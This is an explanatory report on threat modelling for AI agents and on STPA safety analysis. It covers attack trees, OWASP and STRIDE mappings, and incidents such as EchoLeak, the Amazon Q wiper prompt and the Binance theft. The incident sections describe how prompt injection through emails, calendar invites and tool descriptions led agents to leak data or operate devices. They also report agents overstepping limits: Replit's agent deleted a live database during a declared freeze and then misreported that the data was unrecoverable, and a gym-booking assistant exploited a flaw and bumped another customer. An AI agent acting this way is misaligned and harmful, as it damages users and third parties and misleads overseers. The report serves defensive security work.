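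Schneider, a security consultant, builds attack trees from scenarios. The team first maps the agent onto five zones: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. It then traces a realistic attack from zone to zone for every route by which an attacker's content could enter. It turns the most serious scenarios into trees, labels each step with an OWASP category, chooses controls, and asks what would happen if each control failed. Finally, it checks every type of session for the lethal trifecta and goes through MAESTRO's layers for anything it missed.

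If an attack tree starts from a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent", the rest of the tree will be vague too. Schneider avoids this by writing down who the unwanted user is, what they want and why, a technique that the software engineer Jane Cleland-Huang published in 2014. Schneider treats every agent as a possible unwanted user, because it could go wrong by itself or an attacker could turn it against its user. In Schneider's experience, teams tend to forget the second possibility.

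Schneider's worked example is a programming assistant that can read code, start builds and deploy software. It connects to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for that purpose. The attacker publishes a tool server, which is a program that offers tools to agents, and wants the developer's credentials in order to add a hidden backdoor to the company's software. The tree amounts to

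I ∧ (D ∨ R) ∧ C ∧ N

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". I is the developer installing a malicious server that looks harmless. D is a tool description with hidden instructions, and R is a legitimate tool that turns malicious after the developer has approved it. C is the server's access to stored credentials, and N is the agent's ability to connect to the attacker's computer.

If the team blocks C or N, the attack fails however the malicious instructions arrive. Screening only tool descriptions removes D, but the attacker can still use R.

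The tree, which Schneider simplified for publication, wrongly makes I necessary in every case, so checking servers before installation appears to stop the whole attack. But a legitimate tool can turn malicious after the developer installs it. A more accurate version would be ((I ∧ D) ∨ R) ∧ C ∧ N, in which checks at installation stop only one of the two routes. Such a mistake is hard to see in prose, which is a good reason to write the logic out.

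Schneider labels each step under several methods at once:

| Step | Zone | OWASP category | MAESTRO layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer installs a malicious server | Inputs | ASI04, supply chain | 7, ecosystem |
| Tool description hides instructions | Planning | ASI01, goal hijack | 3, agent frameworks |
| Tool changes after approval | Inputs | ASI04, supply chain | 7, ecosystem |
| Server reaches stored credentials | Tool execution | ASI03, privilege abuse | 4, infrastructure |
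| Agent connects to the attacker | Tool execution | ASI02, tool misuse | 4, infrastructure |

A team using only OWASP's list would have recorded four kinds of risk, but not that the attack needs several of them together. MAESTRO places both the credentials and the outgoing connection in layer 4, which suggests that the people who run the infrastructure could stop this attack without changing the model.

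An analyst using STRIDE would probably have recorded the altered tool as tampering and the stolen credentials as information disclosure. The hidden instructions are harder to classify. The closest match is elevation of privilege, since the attacker gains the use of the agent's authority, but an analyst who looks only for missing permission checks could easily overlook it. Tampering doesn't fit because the attacker wrote the original description, and spoofing may not fit because the server may not be pretending to be anyone else.

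The tree also helps a team judge its controls. One suggested control is to take a digital fingerprint of each tool's description when the developer approves it and compare it at every call. This detects a changed description but not a server that changes what it does while keeping the same description, so the limits on credentials and connections have to be enough on their own in that case.

An agent could pass certification without a control that its own attack tree shows it needs. In May 2026, OWASP published a table linking its Top 10 to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, but warned that the table "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". Schneider found that the standard requires limits on which services an agent may reach, but makes checks for changed tool descriptions optional. Its rule on vetting suppliers covers companies that provide models, and a team would have to interpret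 it broadly to cover tool developers.

### The six agencies' guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies sorted the risks of agents into five categories.

- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. The agencies' example is the procurement agent.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure choices made when setting up the system. In the agencies' scenario, a customer support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made when it started. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can therefore use account functions that should need a fresh check, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
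- **Behaviour risks** cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways, including deception and taking shortcuts to a goal.
- **Structural risks** come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world. In one scenario, a small flaw makes agents plan and hand over the same work repeatedly until the system is short of resources. Some of them start to produce false results, which others accept, and one then selects a malicious tool.
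- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can work out which agent or design decision caused an outcome, for example because each agent's log shows only part of what happened.

The agencies discuss tools mostly under structural risks. One such risk is "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. They also discuss tools under accountability, because a tool may act outside the area that the agent's operators monitor. A team that uses these categories should look for tool-related risks in all five.

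The agencies advise organisations to model threats when they plan a deployment, using up-to-date lists such as OWASP's and ATLAS. They recommend using the threat model to choose test scenarios, including some that are unlikely to have come up in the agent's training. They also advise organisations to update their risk models as attacks change and to rehearse how to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent.

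The agencies also warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models focus on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks specific to agents. This criticism is partly out of date, because MITRE has been adding techniques for agents to ATLAS since autumn 2025. OWASP also published a separate list for agents in December 2025, which the agencies include in their further reading.

### Does STRIDE miss attacks on agents?

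Schneider argues that a team can apply STRIDE correctly to every part of an agent and still miss the attack. In one example, an office assistant reads email through a properly authenticated account, filters the documents it retrieves, restricts access to the model, and allows only approved tools. Each component passes review, but an attacker's email can still influence what the assistant retrieves, then its plan, then its choice of tool, until private data leaves the company. Every step uses a function that works as designed. Schneider compares this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

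Leath and Huang make the related argument that the trust boundaries that matter in an agent can change with each request. Designers of ordinary software know in advance which component will send data to which, but an agent's model decides while it is running whether to read a file, query a database or send a message, and an attacker's text may influence that decision.

The six agencies, by contrast, describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems", which run on software and hardware, use networks and face many of the same threats as other networked systems. The agencies therefore want organisations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks, using established practices such as identity management, monitoring and layered defences. A separate discipline for AI could leave gaps where two teams each think the other is responsible.

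These positions conflict less than they seem to. The same guidance calls traditional analysis of separate components "insufficient" for agents and recommends methods that examine the whole system, including STPA-Sec, a security version of a safety engineering method. The agencies' point about existing frameworks is mainly about how an organisation manages the risk. Schneider wants to add scenarios to traditional threat modelling rather than replace it, and accepts that STRIDE reveals the office attack if the analyst applies it to the whole path.

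The weakness therefore comes mostly from examining a diagram one element at a time, which can miss threats that appear only when components are joined. Agents make this worse because an attacker's text can influence many components in turn and, if stored in memory, affect the agent on a later day. A team that already uses STRIDE has little reason to abandon it, but should add the path tracing that OpenAI recommends.

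None of these works tests how much the choice of method matters, for example by applying two methods to the same agent and counting the real flaws each one finds, or by giving one method to two analysts to see whether they agree. The nearest evidence Schneider cites is a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues, who found that people understood attack-defence trees, which also show countermeasures, and considered them useful. But people can like a method that misses important threats. Schneider also sells threat modelling assessments. The case for the newer methods rests on reasoning and worked examples, which justify trying the methods but not ranking them.

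### What researchers have tested

A threat can appear in every list without anyone having carried it out against a working agent. Baek and colleagues therefore designed a scheme that records where researchers have tested each threat as well as what the threat is. They write it as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the affected surface, the part of the system that the attack harms, such as memory or tools. B is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, such as the one between an agent and a tool. P is the security property that the attack violates, such as confidentiality, availability, one of several kinds of integrity, or physical safety. A is the architecture in which researchers tested the attack, such as a single agent or a chain of agents. Each of the four can have several values.

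The analyst needs a description of the system and its boundaries, and fills in one row for each threat. The result is a table of 32 threat families. Baek and colleagues also apply the scheme to individual experiments:

| Experiment | Surface | Boundary | Property violated | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in a tool's results redirect the agent | Reasoning and planning; action and tools | Agent and tool | Integrity of goals, and of actions and authorisation | Single agent |
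| AiTM: altered messages between agents change their answers to test questions | Reasoning and planning | Agent and agent | Integrity of goals, and of interaction and trust | Chain of three agents |
| MAMA: one agent extracts made-up personal data from another | Memory and knowledge | Agent and agent | Confidentiality | Four to six agents, all connected |

The AiTM and MAMA attacks target the same boundary but do different kinds of damage, a difference that a list sorted by boundary would hide. The architecture column also matters, because chains of agents were especially vulnerable to AiTM's altered messages but generally leaked less data than most other arrangements in MAMA. The two experiments measured different properties and gave the attacker different powers, so neither shows that chains are safe or unsafe in general.

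In this scheme, tools can be both a surface that an attack affects and a boundary it crosses. At least nine of the 32 families affect actions and tools. The malicious server in Schneider's tree belongs to the family "tool/inventory poisoning", which includes both malicious tools and tools that change after approval. Baek and colleagues record that this family damages the integrity of trust and of authorised actions, and they record tests of it only on single agents. Schneider's tree includes neither. But the scheme deliberately leaves out the order of events, so it wouldn't show that the attacker also needs access to the credentials and a way to send them out.

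Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026, then looked closely at 22 that carried out attacks and released some of their materials, such as code or test cases, and at 11 benchmarks (standard sets of tests). Prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules), memory poisoning and attacks through tools received the most attention, while human oversight, governance and attacks that persist across sessions received much less. One benchmark, MCPTox, has 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real tool servers.

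Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents and six tested groups. Ten of the 11 benchmarks use single agents. Only seven studies tested a defence, five of them in settings with tools. SafeAgentBench is the only benchmark for physical action and has 750 tasks in a simulated environment.

Baek and colleagues caution that these numbers describe only the selected studies, and that requiring public materials excluded others that may fill some of the gaps. Ten of the benchmarks come from studies among the 22, so the two sets are not independent evidence. They also note that having more studies of a threat does not mean the studies are better, and that published code does not guarantee that anyone has reproduced the results.

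Chu's survey of 116 papers found a similar shortage. It sorted papers by layer and timing, and some fit more than one combination, which gave 144 entries. Only nine (6.3 per cent) concerned slow or hidden attacks on coordination between agents, the ecosystem or governance. Chu was the only person to classify the papers, and warns that the count for any one combination could be off by one. The two surveys searched many of the same databases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had searched separate ones.

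Chu reports that no surveyed benchmark tests attacks across sessions, but Baek and colleagues include AgentLAB, which plants malicious memories in one phase and exploits them in a later scenario. This gap may therefore have begun to close.

Results are hard to compare, even for threats that researchers have tested often. Many studies report an "attack success rate", but success may mean that the model wrote forbidden text, that the agent chose a malicious tool, or that something outside the agent actually changed. Baek and colleagues want researchers to report these separately as model compromise, agent compromise and system impact. An agent might choose a malicious tool in most trials but do no damage because a permission check blocks every call. A study that measured only the choice of tool would count those trials as successful attacks and would not show whether the check worked.

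## What has gone wrong through agents' tools and network connections?

The largest documented loss is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The attackers used one of the company's AI tools to reach two employees' computers. In other cases, an email could make an office assistant leak confidential files, and a hacker got destructive instructions into an official release of a programming assistant. Agents have also done damage without being attacked.

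| Case | Entry point | Authority used | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 (attack shown by researchers) | An email from an outsider | The assistant's access to everything its user could read | Confidential data could leave the company; no known victims | Microsoft changed its servers |
| Amazon Q, 2025 (attack) | An access key with too many permissions | The right to add code to an official release | Destructive instructions reached users but failed to run | New keys and a clean version |
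| Binance, 2026 (attack) | A fake job interview | An engineer's access to an internal AI tool, then a colleague's deployment key | About $6.3 billion stolen | Rebuilt wallet system and AI tool, new access controls |
| Replit, 2025 (agent error) | None | Write access to a live database | Deleted records, later recovered | Separate databases for development and live use |
| Gym booking, 2026 (agent error) | None | A flaw in the gym's booking software | A stranger lost a place on a waiting list | No public report of a repair |

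### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using its user's emails and files. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. An outsider only had to send an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer could then include confidential details in a form that the employee's software would automatically send to the attacker.

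*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw whose exploit also began with an email but needed the victim to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, five months after its discovery.

Copilot had read access but could not send email on its own. The data left through the way its answer appeared on the screen, so a team that listed only the tools that send or change something would have missed this channel. Microsoft had partly guarded against it with a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed links to outside sites, and a list of approved sites from which the display could load images. The researchers got past all three, including the list, because a service on it would pass requests on to other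 sites.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. The 2024 flaw makes it doubtful that EchoLeak was the first. In both cases, the only people known to have extracted data were researchers.

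A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Here too an email carried hidden instructions, but the agent's request to the attacker's site came from OpenAI's servers. A company that monitored only its own computers and network might have had no record of the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against real victims. A threat model should record which computer makes each outgoing connection, because that determines who can block or log it.

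### From a calendar invitation to home devices

The worst outcome in EchoLeak was a data leak, but Nassi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that the same kind of entry point could lead to physical effects. They attacked Google's Gemini assistant on its website, in its mobile app and in Google Assistant. The malicious text arrived in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, which the assistant read when its user asked for help with everyday tasks.

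The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks in five classes, which included planting false memories and misusing the assistant's tools. In some attacks, the assistant operated home devices such as lights and a boiler. In others, it opened other apps on the user's phone, for example to stream video of the user through Zoom or send data out through a web browser. The threat model should therefore include any app the assistant can open, even if it isn't listed as one of the assistant's tools.

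In the attacks on home devices, the boiler received a valid command from an assistant that had the owner's permission to send one. The attacks didn't depend on any flaw in the devices; the assistant was a confused deputy. A check for the lethal trifecta would not reveal this problem, just as it would not in the case of the courier's email that opens the office building's side door.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risks by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles in which analysts weigh how bad an attack's result would be against how feasible the attack is. Of the threats to Gemini's users that they analysed, they rated 73 per cent as high or critical risk. This figure doesn't measure the share of attacks that would work or the share of users in danger, and other analysts might list different threats or rate them differently. The demonstrations are stronger evidence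 than the ratings because they show that the attacks worked on products people were using.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google before publishing. Google's changes included asking users to confirm sensitive actions more often, handling web links more strictly, and filtering for injected instructions. The researchers then reassessed the risks and concluded that such measures could lower them to a range from very low to medium. This is again a rating rather than a measured rate of failed attacks.

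### Compromised and impersonated tools

In July 2025, a hacker put malicious instructions into Amazon Q's own software so that an official update would deliver them. Amazon Q is an AI programming assistant that developers install as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reported that people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, though that total covers all versions since its launch.

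Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company that makes Amazon Q, traced the attack to an access key in the system that automatically builds new versions. The key had more permissions than it needed, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The hacker used the key to add code to the extension's public source, and AWS included that code in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The code contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

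Nobody is known to have lost anything. AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. The hacker told 404 Media that the code was defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. Both could be true, since the hacker could have put the error in deliberately. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* judged the risk to be low, but reported the hacker's claim that the same access could have done much more damage. On either account, users were safe because of an error in the hacker's code, and AWS does not credit any safeguard in the assistant.

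AWS replaced the key, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to stop using 1.84.0, because the malicious code was still on their computers even though it couldn't run. Microsoft could close EchoLeak for everyone by changing its own servers, but AWS also had to get its users to update.

Two later problems in Amazon Q gave attackers different ways to reach the same channel. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that text in a malicious file could make the assistant run some commands without asking the user to confirm them. The user first had to have a chat open and deliberately access the file. This prompt injection took effect because the confirmation step was missing.

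The June 2026 problem was in the software around the model. If a developer opened a malicious project and accepted a prompt to trust it, that software could automatically run commands from the project's settings files. This didn't require tricking the model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) classes the flaw as a failure to enforce a trust boundary. SC Media reported that the commands could have stolen the developer's cloud credentials, and the security company Wiz suggested that attackers might deliver such a project as a fake coding test. AWS released a patch on 12 May, 22 days after it learned of the flaw.

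In a related attack, impersonation, the genuine tool is intact, but the attacker gets someone to install a copy or a lookalike. One of the Binance employees clicked a malicious search advertisement while setting up an AI programming tool and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a widely used program for installing other software. The useful check was on where the download came from. Checking the contents of the genuine Homebrew would not have helped, because the employee never received it.

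The Model Context Protocol (MCP) creates more places where this can happen, because a developer can connect an agent to tool servers from many suppliers. A server may imitate a legitimate one or turn malicious after the developer approves it, but a legitimate server can also deliver hostile text. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an attack involving GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could post a message in a public project, wait for a developer's agent to read it, and have the agent copy material from the developer's private projects into public view.

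GitHub's server worked as intended in that demonstration, so checking its publisher or code would have found nothing wrong. The attack required an access key that covered both public and private projects. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify it as a supply chain problem and the Amazon Q attack, in which the hacker did compromise the supply chain, as tool misuse. Whether the tool itself is malicious matters more than the label, because a team can remove a malicious tool but has to narrow the permissions of a legitimate one.

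### The Binance theft

The attackers spent months preparing the theft from Binance. The tampered copy of Homebrew arrived in June 2026. Binance noticed, replaced the affected computer and changed the related passwords and keys. But by then the attackers had learned who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold and transfer cryptocurrency.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted an engineer through a genuine job-hunting site. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's own report of what happened next. During the second interview, the engineer downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer, and malicious code in it gave the attackers control of the machine. On 20 October they used that computer to access an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise two colleagues' computers. One of those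 computers held a key for deploying new software to Binance's systems.

Nine days later, the attackers used the key to deploy their own software. Several of Binance's wallets then sent cryptocurrency to the attackers' addresses within about four minutes. Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls. It has also replaced the affected computers and revoked the engineers' old credentials.

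People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. The attackers gained the access they used in October through the September interview. The June incident helped them choose their targets, but Binance had otherwise contained it. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, overstates the June incident's role by blaming employees who used AI to write software.

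In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the new element was the victim's AI tool. The other steps relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and a deployment key with excessive permissions. "None of it required a model," he says. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in how companies see such attacks, but his description of the other steps matches Binance's.

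Muncaster's account does not establish how the AI tool gave the attackers access to the other computers, which matters for a threat model. They may have injected instructions that made the tool exceed its purpose, or they may have used it while logged in as the engineer. In the second case, the tool had no basis for refusing their requests, and resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. In either case, the tool was a confused deputy if it had the right to control colleagues' computers and the engineer did not. Binance's decision to rebuild its access controls suggests that the tool had more access than it should have.

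Segal recommends opening unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that a developer can delete afterwards. This would have kept the malicious assignment away from the AI tool and the engineer's credentials. Segal also notes that an employee who has attended a job interview on a company laptop has a personal reason not to report anything suspicious, but does not know whether this played a part at Binance. A company can cheaply reduce that problem by promising in advance not to punish people who come forward.

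### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025, an AI programming agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent, had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that it was not to change anything. But the freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had permission to write to the live database, and no other software stopped it.

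The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the records (Fortune, 2025). According to The Stack, Replit's documentation says that its restore function covers database changes. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the function. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

The agent also said that it had "panicked" after seeing empty results. This explanation is weak evidence for what caused the deletion, because a language model can give a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the real cause, and this agent had just been wrong about the restore function. A clearer cause, and one that Replit could fix, was that the agent could delete live data while working in development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible. Replit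 began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its restore function, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the incident as an example of a rogue agent.

The gym case involved a flaw in someone else's system. An Australian man whom ABC News identified only as Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a morning class. He asked his assistant for help, and it removed someone ahead of him and could not put that customer back. It had also found a way to book classes further in advance than the gym allowed. The assistant was OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, according to Security Affairs' *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack*.

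The accounts differ on what Andrew asked for. Security Affairs reports that he did not ask the assistant to remove anyone. According to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security organisation, he asked whether it could improve his position, and the assistant removed the other booking while "testing its capabilities". AUSCERT says the incident is believed to be Australia's first known autonomous AI-powered cyber attack. The Australian Signals Directorate, commenting on 11 August 2026, instead described it as unintended behaviour and specification gaming.

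The Directorate's description is more useful for prevention because it focuses on the goal and permissions that the user gave the agent. But "cyber attack" describes the gym's position fairly well. An agent exploited a flaw in the gym's software and harmed a customer, and it made little practical difference to the gym that no person had planned it. A company that runs a website therefore has to include other people's agents in its threat model as possible attackers, even when nobody intends harm.

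The Australian Signals Directorate advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review their actions, especially when an agent deals with other people's services. It also warns that agents may find and exploit flaws quickly and on a large scale, and recommends that companies test their software, as GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reported. On 24 September, the Directorate followed this advice with an alert, rated "High", about the risks of misaligned AI to Australian organisations.

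The Replit and gym incidents also needed different remedies. Replit could prevent a repeat by removing its agent's access to live databases. Andrew could have asked his assistant to seek approval before each change, but he couldn't repair the gym's booking software. Unless the gym fixed the flaw, another customer's agent might find it.

### How often do hijacking attempts succeed?

Incidents cannot show how often attacks on agents succeed, because failed attempts rarely become public. Experiments can measure the success rate, but only under test conditions. The most encouraging recent result is still Trajectory Labs' July 2026 test of Claude Code, in which every injection attempt failed.

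Older tests gave much worse results. MCPTox, the 2025 benchmark built on real MCP servers, hides malicious instructions in tool descriptions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, followed them in 72.8 per cent of cases. AgentDojo, from 2024, has 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security tests in which a tool's results contain an attacker's instructions. It became a common starting point for later work, but models and attacks have changed since, so its original scores are now mainly of historical interest.

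The difference between 72.8 per cent and zero does not show that the risk has fallen, because the Trajectory Labs test and MCPTox used different models, agents, tools and attacks. An agent that ignores instructions in a web page may still trust a tool's description, because its developers intend it to use those descriptions when choosing tools. *AgentRedBench* (2026) covers agents connected to online business software, and a company can learn little from a programming agent's score about how its own agent would perform in that setting.

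How often attacks succeed depends as much on the attacker's effort as on the setting. The researchers who got past most of 12 published defences in October 2025 had adapted their attacks to each one. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks may therefore show only that the attacks were weak or that the defence's developers already knew about them.

Researchers also count attempts in different ways. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, and an attacker makes 100 attempts on each company. The chance of at least one success against a given company is

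1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If an attack succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts and each company faces 100 independent attempts, it will succeed at least once against about 63 per cent of companies, so researchers could correctly report either figure. The per-company figure is usually more relevant to a company whose agent reads email from strangers, because sending another email costs almost nothing. Real attempts are not fully independent, however. If the first 99 fail for the same reason, the next one will probably fail too.

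An attack's measured success rate also depends on which trials are counted. If an agent comes across the malicious text in 40 of 100 trials and follows it in 20, the attack succeeds in 20 per cent of all trials but in 50 per cent of those in which the agent read the text. The first figure is lower because the agent often did not find the text, which an attacker may be able to overcome by sending more of it.

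A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is not very capable. It may accept an attacker's instruction but fail to complete the several steps it requires. A more capable model might follow fewer such instructions but do more damage when it does, so a team that upgrades its model should repeat its tests even if the old model scored well.

The most useful figures for a team come from attacks on its own agent, set up with the tools and permissions it will have in deployment. The team should record how many attempts the attackers were given, whether they could adapt, and what each successful attack changed outside the agent.

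## How does control-based safety analysis find unsafe commands to machines?

Control-based safety analysis starts from the harm to be prevented and works back to the commands that could cause it. The main method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. An analyst draws who controls what in a system, then identifies when giving each command, or failing to give it, would be dangerous. The method suits machines under an agent's control because a harmful command can be valid, as it was when the hijacked Gemini assistant operated a boiler.

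### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older hazard analysis methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and eventually the tank bursts. Engineers estimate how likely each failure is and put barriers between them. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this approach worked well for electromechanical equipment but misses many accidents in systems that depend on software.

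One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors in the legs were supposed to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these false signals, yet nobody had written them into the software's requirements. The sensors and the software both behaved as specified, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

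Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as its controllers keep it within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller can be software, a pilot, a company's management or a regulator. Each relies on a "process model", its picture of whatever it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. The lander's process model was wrong, so it gave a command that would have been right on the ground.

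### Why the analysis starts with losses

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended STPA to deliberate attacks and called the result STPA-Sec. The steps are the same, but the analyst also considers sabotage as a cause of unsafe commands. They wanted security teams to focus less on the attacker and more on the design that let the system enter a vulnerable state.

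The main argument for control-based analysis is that defenders can change their own system but not their enemies. Khan and Madnick add in *Cybersafety* that a list of known attackers leaves out the unknown ones, including insiders. A speed limit built into a robot arm protects people nearby whether a dangerous command comes from a hacker, a software bug or a confused employee, so the designers don't need to anticipate all three.

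Starting from losses also keeps the work manageable. A loss is something the people responsible for the system refuse to accept, such as an injury or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Protecting our energy infrastructure* gives the example of wet stairs as a hazard and a broken ankle as a loss. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards. Later lists get much longer, but the analyst can trace every entry back to one of these hazards.

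Naming the losses is harder than it sounds. Madnick says that companies often have trouble identifying their "crown jewels" when the MIT researchers ask.

### The four kinds of unsafe control action

An unsafe control action is a command, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives four kinds to check for every command. They apply as follows to the assistant's command to unlock the side door of the imaginary office building.

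| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Firefighters arrive and the door stays locked |
| Given when harmful | The assistant unlocks the door for a burglar |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant unlocks the door before the guard has checked the courier |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The door stays unlocked for an hour after the delivery |

The last kind applies only to commands with a duration. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) gives the example of a reconnaissance aircraft that stalls because it holds a turn too long.

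The first row is easy to overlook in security work, where the usual remedy is to take permissions away. If firefighters rely on the assistant to let them in and the manager removes its control of the door, the manager has replaced one unsafe control action with another.

### A generator, step by step

Khan and Madnick applied the method, with a few additions, to a small industrial power plant. Its gas turbine drives a 21-megawatt generator that supplies about 60 per cent of the site's electricity, and the public grid supplies the rest. They focused on the automatic voltage regulator, which controls the generator's voltage by strengthening or weakening the magnetic field inside it.

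The first step is to name the losses and hazards. Losing the generator, for example, would cost about $11 million, plus several million more for repairs and lost revenue. Khan and Madnick's early attempts to define hazards for the whole plant were either too vague to be useful or described the failure of a single component. They eventually listed the functions the plant had to perform and took the opposite of each one as a hazard.

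The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The generator and circuit breakers are at the bottom. The devices that control them directly, including the regulator, are one level up, and a plant-wide control system is above those. An operator supervises that system, engineers write the operator's instructions, and managers set policy for everyone. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. Khan and Madnick identified the upper levels by repeatedly asking who controlled the controller. They also drew the plant's links to the grid and to its gas, oil and water supplies.

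In the third step, they went through the regulator's commands in each relevant state of the plant, and they discuss twelve unsafe control actions. Several concern the ratio of the generator's voltage to its frequency:

ratio = V / f

If the ratio of voltage to frequency is too high, the generator's iron core overheats and can be damaged within seconds. At 13,800 volts, the ratio rises by a fifth, from 230 at 60 hertz to 276 at 50 hertz, so a voltage that is safe at full speed can be dangerous when the generator turns more slowly. If the field is too weak, the generator can fall out of step with the grid and wreck its coupling to the turbine. No fixed list of forbidden commands would cover both cases, because a command to strengthen the field is harmful when the ratio is too high but necessary when the field is too weak.

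The last step is to trace how each unsafe control action could arise, including how an attacker could cause it. The controller may issue an unsafe command, perhaps because its feedback is false, or it may issue a safe one that the equipment does not carry out. Khan and Madnick worked through several ways an attacker could cause one of the overheating cases.

| Entry point | Precondition | Effect | Fix |
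|---|---|---|---|
| The voltage reading | The operator has no separate reading to compare it with | The regulator corrects an error that does not exist | An independent reading for the operator |
| The reported state of a circuit breaker | The regulator depends on this report, which comes from outside its own control loop | The regulator responds to the wrong situation | An interlock that ties the voltage to the breaker and the frequency |
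| The regulator's software | A contractor has access for maintenance | The regulator follows a different rule | Tighter policy on contractors' access |
| The switch between operating modes | Someone can change it remotely | The attacker's setting overrides the regulator | A physical switch |
| The operator's written procedure | The control room has no paper copy | The operator enters the wrong voltage | New rules for storing and opening procedures |

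An overflux relay, which detects the dangerous ratio, could protect the generator in all five cases. It costs only about $6,000, but the plant did not have one. Owners have traditionally fitted these relays only to generators above 100 megawatts, so an experienced engineer might have noticed the gap without STPA. The breaker report is better evidence for STPA. It came up only because the method required Khan and Madnick to list everything that could affect the regulator's decisions, including equipment outside its control loop.

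A protective device helps only if the attacker can't disable it too. The MIT Energy Initiative describes another study of such a plant, where an upgrade had removed a mechanical bolt that stopped the turbine from spinning too fast and had left that job entirely to software. The change reduced the need for maintenance and stressful tests, but it meant that someone who altered the software could defeat both the normal controls and the last safeguard. The researchers suggested bringing the bolt back or adding a separate electronic safeguard.

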